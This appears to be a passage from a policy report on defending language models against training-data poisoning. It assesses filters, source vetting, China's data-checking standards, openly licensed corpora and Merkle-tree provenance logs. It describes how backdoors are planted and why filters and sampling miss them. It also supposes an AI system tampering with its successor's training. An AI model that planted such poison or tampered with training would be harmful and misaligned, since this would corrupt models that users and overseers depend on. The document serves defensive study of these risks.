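Developers already filter their training text, mostly to remove spam, duplicates and poor writing. These filters catch poison only if it has the same faults. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. The difference was not significant. A filter for unpredictable text might catch gibberish, but the most effective poison in the experiment by Hu and colleagues read like routine technical writing,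 so a filter would have little to detect.

Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish but preserved the meaning of about two-thirds of slanted claims.

Smaller datasets are not necessarily easier to screen. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test on a set of mathematics problems with 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones. The researchers tried three statistical detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most versions of these filters caught none of the poisoned examples. Draganov and colleagues found a form of poisoning that none of the 11 data-level defences they tested reliably stopped.

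Checking content is therefore not enough. A developer also needs to know where the text came from, and someone needs to examine the finished model in case poison got through.

Filters are still useful, especially against attacks that need a lot of poison. If a filter had removed 99.5% of the 500,000 documents that Hu and colleagues used, 2,500 would have remained, and with that many their rare-string trigger hardly worked. The same filter would hinder an attacker who needs only 250 documents much less. Combining good filters with restrictions on sources might stop complex backdoors but let some simple ones through.

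Audits of finished models may improve. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) examines triggers made of up to ten strings that must all appear together. In its experiments, a defender given examples labelled as containing the trigger or not could learn to recognise it from about as many examples as the attacker had used to plant it. Backdoors planted through data may therefore lack the mathematical protection that Choudhary and colleagues proved for some backdoors written directly into a model's weights. But the defender must first find inputs that set off the backdoor, which remains difficult.

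Other defences work while the model is in use. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* uses a small extra model to extract the real requirements from a user's request for a circuit, which tends to remove the trigger. This cut attack success to below 10% at every model size. The method probably suits circuit design better than open-ended writing, because a circuit has a definite function for the small model to extract. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs. Such a check could stop an agent from downloading a malicious program, but it would be less likely to catch a subtle flaw in code the agent wrote.

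### Which attackers source vetting would stop

How well source vetting works depends mainly on what the attacker can reach. The table sorts attackers by their access to the training process.

| Attacker | What they can change | Effect of vetting sources |
|---|---|---|
| Web author | Public pages, comments, Wikipedia articles, content on expired domains | Stops most attacks if the developer excludes text that outsiders can edit |
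| Data vendor | Example answers and ratings sold for post-training | Excludes some dishonest companies, but may miss a dishonest worker at an honest one |
| Insider | Training data, filters and possibly the weights | Almost none |

An attacker who can only publish text on the web is in the weakest position. Banerjee and Aarne expect terrorist groups to be largely limited to crude attacks of this sort. Vetting could block most of these attackers, but approving a list of respectable websites would not be enough, because a newspaper that checks its articles carefully may still publish readers' comments on the same page. The developer would have to remove the comments or get the articles directly from the publisher.

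Outsiders can also influence post-training without selling anything to the developer. Banerjee and Aarne point out that if a company trains on users' ratings, attackers could get a chatbot to give bad answers and then rate them highly. Under a vetted-data regime, the company would need to treat those ratings as public data, even though it collects them itself.

A data vendor is the closest match to an accredited chip supplier. Vendors deserve inspection because a small amount of poisoned data can be effective in post-training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. A later round of training on clean preference data disabled the backdoor. This suggests that developers should buy data for different stages from unrelated vendors, so that no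 single vendor can poison every stage. This is a useful extra precaution, but the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived several clean stages.

An insider can add poison after the checks or replace the finished weights, so stopping one requires controls on staff and computers. Banerjee and Aarne count senior executives as insiders because executives may have the authority to override security rules. They also consider that an AI system helping to build its successor could one day tamper with the training. Such a system would have the same access as a human insider, and vetting the original sources would not stop it either.

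Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, and a state can use any of these routes. If a developer stopped using the open web, an intelligence service could still set up a data company or recruit an employee. Either would take longer than publishing text online and would give investigators a company or person to trace.

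## China's rules for checking training data

Since 2024 China has had detailed rules on how companies must check the data they use to train chatbots and other generative AI services. Because some Chinese developers make models close to the frontier, the rules offer evidence on whether a vetted-data regime would keep out poisoned data and how far it would set developers back.

The first detailed text was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003, from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It set out what a company should assess and report when registering its AI service with the authorities, a procedure called filing. The current version is GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on TC260-003 that took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration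 of China published it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

A standards catalogue lists the 2025 text as recommended, so it is not binding in itself. But companies have a strong reason to follow it, because its introduction lists filing among its uses. Both texts cover only services for the public, so they would not cover a model for a ministry's own analysts, which is the kind a trusted foundry would produce.

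### The steps a developer follows

The developer first checks each data source, which may be a web domain, a company that sells data or an open dataset. Before collecting data from a source, it takes a random sample and must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collecting the data, it samples again and must leave out the source if it exceeds the same limit.

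The second check matters for datasets that are only lists of web addresses. The standard treats whatever a developer downloads from such a list as data the developer collected itself, so the downloaded data needs its own records and a new check. This offers some protection against attackers who buy expired domains.

The developer must also keep evidence of where its data came from. It needs the licence for open datasets and a collection record for data it collected itself. A commercial seller must provide a contract, commitments about the data's source, quality and safety, and supporting material, which the developer must review. If the seller can't provide these, the developer must not use the data. For text that users typed into a chatbot, the developer needs a record of their permission.

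Next, the developer filters all the data with keyword lists, classification models (programs that sort text into categories) and manual spot checks. An assessor then samples the records and the filtered data. The table gives the current thresholds.

| Check | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before collection | Random sample, no size given | At most 5% prohibited content |
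| Each source, after collection | Random sample, no size given | At most 5% prohibited content |
| Origin records for self-collected data | 1,000 items | A record for every item |
| Manual check of content | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Automated check of content | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The 5% limits and the duty to keep records are requirements. The sample sizes and pass rates in the last three rows come from an appendix marked "for reference". In 2024 the 4,000-item and 10% checks were requirements, but they applied once to the whole corpus. The current version applies them separately to text, images, audio and video, which covers more data, but it no longer requires them.

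The rules also require annotators, the people who write or label training examples, to pass an assessment, and bar them from reviewing their own work on the same task. These requirements make it harder for one dishonest annotator to slip in bad examples, although the assessment covers skill and knowledge of the rules, not loyalty.

Under TC260-003, a company could do the whole assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. At least three responsible managers had to sign an in-house report, though one person could sign in two of these roles. The report could find that the company only partly met the requirements. American foundries, by contrast, have to satisfy government inspectors. Chinese AI companies also helped draft the 2025 standard, including Baidu, DeepSeek and the cloud divisions of Alibaba and Huawei.

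### What the checks look for

An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks, 29 of which apply to training data. The first eight are violations of "socialist core values", including separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography, false information and calls to overthrow the socialist system. Nine more cover discrimination. The other 12 cover commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement, and violations of personal rights, such as privacy.

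Most poisoned data would contain none of these. A document that pairs a trigger with gibberish breaks no political rule, and neither does a routine-looking technical page that teaches an agent to download an attacker's program. A reviewer might classify slanted claims about a company as false information, but would first have to recognise that they were false.

The standard uses the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translated both texts. It mostly chose "safety" because the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate sabotage.

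The 2025 standard added one direct measure against poisoning that TC260-003 lacked. Developers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by further training or by making the model unlearn certain material. Assessors confirm that the company has a detection method and has kept records of using it, but the standard sets no minimum detection rate and does not require testing the method on planted backdoors. By contrast, for prohibited output, the standard calls for at least 1,000 test questions and acceptable answers to 90% of them. Since current scanners miss many backdoors, a company could follow the inspection rule and still release a poisoned model.

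In 2024, companies had to assess the supply chain for their chips and software, and the committee recommended chips that check their own software at start-up. The 2025 standard is weaker here because it has no equivalent clauses, though it still requires developers to separate the systems that train a model from those that serve its users.

A companion standard specifically covers pretraining and fine-tuning data. CSET translated a draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. It reported that China had issued the final version in April 2025, but said it could not find the full text publicly. The final version may therefore contain stronger measures against poisoning.

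### Whether the sampling would find poison

Suppose reviewers could recognise every poisoned document they read. The arithmetic is then the same as for sampling chips. If *k* of the *N* documents in a corpus are poisoned, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*

In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a model trained on 260 billion tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, that corpus has 260 million documents. The manual check's minimum sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.4% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones. Doubling the corpus without adding poisoned documents would roughly halve that chance.

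| Corpus | Documents | Chance that 4,000 include any poison | Documents to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 billion tokens | 260 million | 0.4% | 3.1 million |
| 10 trillion tokens | 10 billion | 0.01% | 120 million |
| 100 trillion tokens | 100 billion | 0.001% | 1.2 billion |

No manual check can be large enough, because at one minute per document, reviewing 4,000 documents would take one person about 67 hours, while reviewing 1.2 billion would take 10,000 people a year of full-time work.

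Even if the sample happened to include a few poisoned documents, the corpus would still pass, because a 96% pass rate allows 160 bad documents in 4,000. The limit on sources could also miss the attack. If an attacker placed all 250 documents on a website with 10,000 pages, the documents would make up 2.5% of the site, half the permitted share. These thresholds suit prohibited content, because slightly more or less of it makes little difference to the model, but they do not suit poison.

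The automated check is more likely to include poisoned documents. A 10% sample would contain about 25 of the 250 on average and would almost never miss all of them. The filtering stage covers all the data, so a program should examine every poisoned document at least once, but it screens for other things. If someone built a reliable detector for poison, Chinese developers could run it at a stage that already exists.

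The records could also help after an attack. A developer that found poisoned data from one domain could look up what else it had collected there and retrain without it. But a record of the domain doesn't identify who wrote a comment on one of its pages.

### What is known about enforcement

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a four-month campaign on 30 April 2026. The campaign would examine whether companies had registered their models, how they reviewed safety and how secure their training datasets were, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) reported that the first phase also covered data poisoning. The regulator had run a similar campaign a year earlier, and MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign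 to target new security risks* (2026) describes poisoning as one of the emerging risks added to the 2026 campaign.

In July the regulator reported that in the first phase, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, and had removed nine open-source datasets that broke the rules. Zhejiang province ordered improvements that covered training text safety and data poisoning, and Jiangsu opened a channel for tips about violations, including poisoning. DeepSeek added anomaly detection software to its data collection and preparation to keep malicious samples from secretly manipulating its models.

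DeepSeek's change is the clearest sign that the campaign affected defences against poisoning at a leading developer. However, the regulator did not explain how the software works or say whether anyone has tested it. It also did not say what was wrong with the nine datasets, which may have contained prohibited content but no poisoned data.

Some of what Chinese officials call poisoning may be closer to advertising. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026) describes marketing services that influence the sources AI systems use. These services may change what a chatbot recommends, but that is a different problem from a hidden backdoor in a military model.

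The second phase concentrated on what people made with AI. According to the regulator's September report, the companies behind the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie had tightened their review of raw training text. But none of the seven kinds of violation the report describes as warnings to others, such as fake disaster scenes and face-swapped celebrities, involves training data. Companies that refused to correct problems with AI products could face warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

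Neither report gives a count of developers that failed a check of their training data. CSET doubted that the stricter parts of the standard could be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. The campaign shows that the regulator is willing to act on a large scale, but there is little public evidence that anyone outside the companies looks closely at the data used to train frontier models.

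### Whether the rules slowed Chinese developers

The gap between leading Chinese models and the best American ones is small. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far models whose weights anyone can download trail closed models. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken it, and the gap had grown to 93 days. DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 95 days.

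Other estimates are similar or somewhat larger. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag of open-weight models at three months on its own index, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about four. Estimates vary more with the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Three months may therefore understate the lag on unfamiliar work. All these estimates leave out models that companies have kept private, and Raschka's also excludes Chinese models with closed weights.

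The trend makes it unlikely that the rules were a heavy burden. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the gap peaked at nearly ten months around December 2024, then shrank to between two and three and a half months as DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers released stronger models. TC260-003 came out in February 2024, so most of the catching up happened while the rules applied. By Raschka's count, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release, even though Chinese filing rules are unlikely to have shaped it.

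None of this isolates the effect of the rules, because other factors both widen and narrow the gap. A shortage of computing power probably widens it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand. That was a shortage of computers for running the model, but a company in that position has little to spare for training the next one. The newsletter Interconnects judged that Moonshot was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI on "far, far fewer resources".

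Copying American models could narrow the gap. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" AI theft, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). If Chinese developers have learned from American models in this way, that may have hidden some of the delay caused by the data rules, so the rules could have set them back by more than three months.

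A shortage of data is harder to separate from the effects of the rules. CSET's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), a translation of a Chinese government draft, treats data as a growing bottleneck, especially for robots and other systems that interact with the physical world. Content rules could contribute to a shortage of text, but they probably don't explain a shortage of recordings from factories.

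The rules seem to have done little harm to model performance, most likely because they exclude so little data. Developers can still train on most of the open web, including pages by unknown authors, as long as they filter out prohibited content and keep records. Rules strict enough to stop poisoning would have to exclude much more, so China's experience is weak evidence of how far models trained under them would fall behind.

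## Language models trained only on documented or openly licensed data

China's rules leave most of the open web in a model's training data. A few research groups have been much stricter about sources, mainly for copyright reasons, and have published how well their models perform. None of them screened for poisoned data, but their results are the best available guide to how much capability a model would lose if its sources were vetted.

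The groups differ in which text they accept. The Common Pile, a mostly North American project, accepts text only if its owner has released it under an open licence or it is in the public domain. Switzerland's Apertus project accepts any public web page whose owner has not opted out of its use by AI developers. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes the data behind its OLMo models so that anyone can inspect it, but trains them on unlicensed web text.

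### What the Common Pile admits

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of text from 30 sources, including research papers, public code, court decisions, patents, old books and Wikipedia. The paper defines an open licence as one that lets anyone use, change and share the text for any purpose, which excludes licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation.

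Licence labels are unreliable, so the researchers did a lot of checking by hand. People often repost someone else's work under a licence they have no right to grant (licence laundering), and the researchers left out several large datasets because of this. Software searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for Creative Commons marks. The researchers then reviewed the 1,000 largest domains it found and kept 537. They also picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels and transcribed 1.1 million videos. They excluded text written by language models, because it is unclear whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce openly licensed text.

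The raw collection was 7.6 terabytes. Filters for language, quality and duplication cut it to 1.8 terabytes, and about four-fifths of the removed data was code. The remaining text amounts to about 460 billion tokens at four bytes per token, the ratio the researchers reported. Only about 15 billion of those tokens came from ordinary web pages with a confirmed licence.

### How the Comma models scored

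Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and one on 2 trillion. They did not have that much text, so they repeated it. The shorter run used about 316 billion distinct tokens. It used the most useful sources six times but only a quarter of the patents. The longer run used the same mixture twice, so some sources appeared 16 times.

The table compares the Comma models with others of about the same size. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. All scores are percentages.

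| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| MPT (MosaicML) | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 30.2 | 77.6 | 27.3 |
| **Comma-1T** | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| **Comma-2T** | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
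| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

On average, Comma did about as well as models with the same training budget and no licence restrictions. The comparison somewhat favours Comma, because it came out in June 2025 and the other models in 2023 and 2024, so its developers had newer methods for filtering data and finishing a training run. Going by release dates, Comma-2T was roughly one and a half to two years behind models of its own size and budget. It was much further behind the best models of 2025, as the Qwen3 scores show.

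### Less text, less computing and missing kinds of text

A standard estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a model is

C ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. This gives about 4 × 10²² operations for Comma-1T and 1.7 × 10²⁴ for Qwen3 8B, or about 40 times as many. Much of the gap between them would probably exist whatever the licences said.

In a smaller experiment, Kandpal and colleagues isolated the effect of the training text by training identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on the Comma data averaged 40.8% on seven tests. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of unlicensed web pages, averaged 43.7%, and the model trained on OSCAR, a lightly filtered one, averaged 40.9%. Models trained on the other openly licensed datasets scored between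 36% and 38%.

Most of the 2.9-point deficit against FineWeb came from tests of everyday common sense. The model trained on the Comma data scored 8.3 points lower on HellaSwag and 7.6 points lower on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about physical objects. It matched the FineWeb model on MMLU and on school science questions, but models this small score only slightly better than guessing on MMLU, so the MMLU result means little. The researchers point out that personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sport matter most for HellaSwag, and their collection has little of these.

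The larger models show the same pattern. In the table, every model trained on unlicensed text scored between 74% and 78% on HellaSwag, whether the training ran for 1 trillion tokens or 36 trillion. Comma scored 62.6%, and training it on another trillion tokens of the same text raised its score by less than two points. More computing doesn't seem to make up for the missing blogs and tutorials.

On MMLU and programming, Comma mostly beat the older models with equal budgets, while Qwen3 beat them all by a wide margin. Qwen3's lead there probably comes from more training and newer methods, and the licences matter mainly because they limit the amount of available text. That limit had not yet stopped progress at Comma's scale, since the second trillion tokens raised the overall average by 2.7 points. But a developer would have to repeat the whole filtered Common Pile 78 times to match Qwen3's 36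 trillion tokens, and the researchers considered 16 repetitions excessive.

### Apertus and the opt-out rule

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the Apertus models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released them in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Training the larger model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, about 160 times as many as Comma-1T. The team estimates that repeating this training run would take about 90 days on 4,096 processors.

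The main admission rule uses robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages of a website automated visitors may collect. The team checked this file for the million largest English domains and the million largest in other languages, excluding those no longer online in January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers at that point, the team deleted its pages from every earlier crawl, back to 2013. If a site had no such file, the team kept its text. The rule removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. For code, the team required a permissive licence.

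Obeying robots.txt removes so little text that it should do little harm to performance. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) measured the effect and found no significant gap. Its models were small enough to train on an academic budget, and it warns that a gap may open as more website owners opt out.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, is a fair comparison for Apertus because it came in the same two sizes and was also trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The table gives average scores before post-training.

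| Model | General language understanding | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 |

The small Apertus model matched or beat its Llama counterpart, helped by a set of knowledge tests that covers many languages. The large one fell well behind its Llama counterpart on facts. The opt-out rule can hardly be the reason, since both Apertus models followed it. A more likely cause is the large model's learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. A year later, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) doubled that rate in *Apertus 1.5*, got better results, and concluded that the original setting had probably been too low.

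After post-training, Apertus 70B averaged 54.4% on mathematics and programming, compared with 74.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and 76.3% for Qwen3 32B. Hernández-Cano and colleagues had not yet used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as many rival developers had, so the rules on pretraining data are probably not the main cause of this gap either.

They tested a licence rule for post-training data directly by training a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model once on a popular set of example conversations and once on the same set without its restrictively licensed material. With the filtered set, the score on one version of the MMLU exam fell from 53.8% to 39.1%, and the score on a stricter version fell from 51.3% to 25.3%, which is what guessing would give. The average across the other 11 tests did not change, which suggests that the filtered set had too few examples of the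 expected answer format, not that the model lost knowledge. A developer could probably fix this cheaply by writing new examples.

### OLMo and the models of 2026

OLMo 2 scored higher than Apertus 70B on tests of factual knowledge, with less than half as many parameters. Its developers concentrated on English, which helps on many of these tests, but the result also shows that developers can publish their training data and still build a good model. Documentation lets an investigator who later suspects poisoning search the actual text, but it doesn't by itself keep any data out of the training set.

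Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail those released only as weights. They say few fully open models exist because development is growing more complex and costly. Their own project ran short of computing power. They trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 on 2 trillion additional tokens, half of what they had planned, to free machines for the next project. They trained the smaller version on 4 trillion additional tokens. It leads fully open models of its class on knowledge tests and follows instructions better than every other model in their comparison, including those with undisclosed training data.

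*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on text from the Common Pile. It performed better than other models of its size trained on permissively licensed data, but worse than models trained on legally riskier data.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) presents Soofi S, a model developed in Germany. Its developers document every data source and how often they repeated it. They bought one commercial collection, Genios, which makes up 1.3% of the first training phase. The licence forbids redistributing the collection, so outsiders can see its share of the mixture but not its text. A trusted regime that bought publishers' archives would face the same restriction and would need cleared inspectors to read them.

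### How much admissible text there is

The stricter the rule, the smaller the supply.

| Corpus | Tokens | Compared with Qwen3 | Condition for web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile after filtering | About 0.46 trillion | 1.3% | Open licence |
| Apertus 1.0 training run | 15 trillion, including repeats | 42% | No known opt-out |
| Qwen3 training run | 36 trillion | 100% | Not disclosed |
| Frontier corpus assumed by Banerjee and Aarne | 100 trillion | About 280% | None assumed |

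The supply of open text is growing. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. The Common Pile is mostly English, and Common Corpus, another collection, has a similar amount of text in more languages. Even if the supply doubled or tripled, it would still be far smaller than a frontier corpus.

The amount of data left after filtering can depend heavily on whether unknown sites are included by default. When Xu and colleagues added images, they considered MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with pictures. Removing the sites known to have opted out would exclude about 2% of it, while admitting only sites whose robots.txt file was already on record would exclude about 96%. A security regime would need the second kind of rule, because the people running it have to know something about a source before trusting it.

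Suppliers can also stop licensing their text. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) reports that the licence for the full text of a Finnish news agency's archive ended in February 2025. A developer who had relied on that licence would need a new agreement before using the archive to train its next model.

### Why a licence is not a security check

A licence sets out how a text may be used, but it doesn't establish who wrote the text or why. The sites that use open licences most often let strangers contribute. About 43% of Comma's training mixture came from wikis, public code, code discussions, the question site Stack Exchange and chat logs, based on the proportions Kandpal and colleagues published. Anyone can join these sites, and an attacker could easily release poisoned code under an open licence.

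An attacker could also exploit the way the researchers collected some of this text. They took Wikipedia from a public snapshot, which Carlini and colleagues had already described as a weak point. They then trained Comma on Wikipedia six times over. If repeating one poisoned document six times works as well as using six separate documents, an attacker would need only about 42 documents instead of the 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiment. No one seems to have tested this, but it could be a problem for any regime that makes up for a small corpus by repeating it.

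Government, court and patent records and old books are the hardest sources to tamper with, but they made up only about 11% of Comma's training mixture. They were a much larger share of the collection, but most of that share was patents, whose wording is very unlike ordinary prose, and the researchers used only a quarter of the patents.

An opt-out rule protects even less, because an attacker who wants a page in the training data won't block crawlers. The rule could make poisoning slightly worse if careful publishers opt out, since everyone else's pages would then make up a larger share of the corpus. Apertus's developers deliberately added a small set of artificial poisoned examples to its training data to study how poisoning works, and they published the examples.

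Comma is therefore an imperfect guide to how a security regime would affect a model's performance. Such a regime could admit a newspaper archive that Kandpal and colleagues had to leave out, provided the developer had a legal right to use it. But it would have to exclude or closely examine the code and question sites that probably made Comma strong at programming. The first change would tend to improve a model and the second to weaken it, and no published model shows which effect would be larger.

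### When removing text is cheap

Developers sometimes remove a subject from the training data so that a model cannot help with it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

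Moonshot tried something similar on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the test was Moonshot's own, and the company removed the material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises.

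The 9.5-point loss is small beside the 48-point gain over the earlier model. General programming skill evidently carries over to hacking, so the model didn't need much of the specialised text on hacking. This is mildly encouraging for a trusted regime because it suggests that excluding suspect sources on a subject need not ruin a model's ability in it. The model still got worse at hacking, which would matter to a ministry that wanted to use it to find vulnerabilities in its own networks.

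Both cases involved a narrow subject that a filter could detect. A licence rule instead excludes text based on who owns it, so it removed most of the web's blogs and tutorials.

### What licensed text costs

A developer could buy some of the missing text, but it could be expensive. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a pretraining corpus, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. In the largest settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, and a court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026). The settlement covers roughly 500,000 books, at about $3,000 each.

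At 100,000 tokens per book, $3,000 per book is 3 cents a token. A trillion tokens would take 10 million books and cost $30 billion. Damages for past copying are not a market price, but at least one licensing offer was of the same order of magnitude. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins asked authors to accept a three-year AI licence worth $5,000 per title, split equally between author and publisher. A large buyer would expect a discount, and older or more obscure books should cost less.

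Online discussion is much cheaper per token to license than books. Reddit disclosed before its 2024 stock market listing that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total, for terms of two to three years. Such licences cover an enormous amount of the everyday conversation that Comma lacked, but they don't make the text trustworthy, because pseudonymous users wrote it and Reddit cannot vouch for them. Book publishers know who their authors are, and a security regime that paid their higher prices would be paying partly for that knowledge.

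### Whether synthetic text could fill the gap

Text written by other models is the cheapest substitute, and recent projects use a lot of it. Apertus 1.5 added synthetic and machine-translated text to its pretraining data, and about a third of its example conversations include step-by-step reasoning written by a larger model. Alibaba's Qwen models also judged which of Apertus's answers were better. Training on those judgements raised the large Apertus model's average on the team's own tests from 55.3% to 61.2%.

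Using other companies' models to write or judge training data undermines the purpose of vetting the sources. Xu and colleagues can list every dataset they used, but not what those models were trained on, because the companies do not disclose it. A backdoor or bias in one of those models may carry over to a model trained on the data. A backdoor that needs a rare trigger might never activate while the model writes ordinary text. Slanted opinions are more likely to carry over, as Graf and colleagues found when they had a model rewrite poisoned pages.

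Even a clear rule against training on outside models' text is easy to break. Agaram's developers let the leading commercial models help with planning and code for their small Tamil language model, but not write the answers it would learn from. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that an audit of one training round found text written by commercial models in two places. In one, Anthropic's Claude had rewritten 37 lines, including some answers. The developers kept those examples out of the released model. They found the problem because they had good records, which a much larger project would need for every passage a model wrote.

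A stricter regime could allow only a writing model that was itself trained on vetted text. A model like Comma-2T is the obvious candidate. It would be a poor teacher for a frontier model, but it could still turn vetted reference works into tutorials and everyday explanations, which are scarce in openly licensed text. Kandpal and colleagues' small-scale experiment could be used to test whether this narrows the gap on HellaSwag. The test would take little compute, since each model in the experiment needed only 28 billion tokens.

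## Proving which data a model was trained on

The Common Pile and Apertus teams published what they trained on, but a buyer has to trust them that the lists are complete. A ministry that paid for a model trained on vetted data would want evidence that the developer used only those data. Repeating the training would cost as much as the first run and would not provide proof, because tiny differences in how processors do arithmetic usually lead to different weights even when the data are identical. The developer therefore has to gather evidence during training, in a chain of records from the original web page to the finished model.

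### From a web page to a finished model

The chain starts when a program downloads a page and records its address, the time and the page's hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. The program then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since.

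A frontier corpus may contain 100 billion documents, so an auditor needs something shorter than a list of hashes. A Merkle tree reduces the list to a single hash, called the root, by combining the hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one remains. Here is a tree for four documents, with two-digit numbers in place of real hashes. Each pair combines into the last two digits of 7 times the left number plus 3 times the right number.

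| Level | Codes |
|---|---|
| Documents | News report 17, court ruling 42, patent 30, repair manual 63 |
| Pairs | Report and ruling 45, patent and manual 99 |
| Root | 12 |

The developer publishes the root, 12, before training. If someone later edits the patent so that its hash becomes 31, the second pair becomes 06 and the root becomes 33, which doesn't match the published 12.

The tree also lets the developer prove that the patent was in the corpus without revealing the other documents. The developer gives the auditor the patent and two codes, 63 and 45. The auditor hashes the patent to get 30, combines 30 with 63 to get 99, and combines 45 with 99 to get the root, 12. With only 100 possible codes, a dishonest developer could easily find another document that gives the same root, but with SHA-256 doing so is infeasible. For 100 billion documents, the proof needs only 37 hashes, or about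 1,200 bytes.

Before training, developers filter raw pages, remove duplicates and convert the text into tokens. For each step, a log should contain the root of the input corpus, the hash of the program that changed it and the root of the output corpus. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such logs partly because the logs help investigators find the step at which poison entered. To guard against an insider swapping a good filter for a weak one, they also suggest requiring several people to approve each change to a filter, and planting known bad samples to check whether the filter still catches them.

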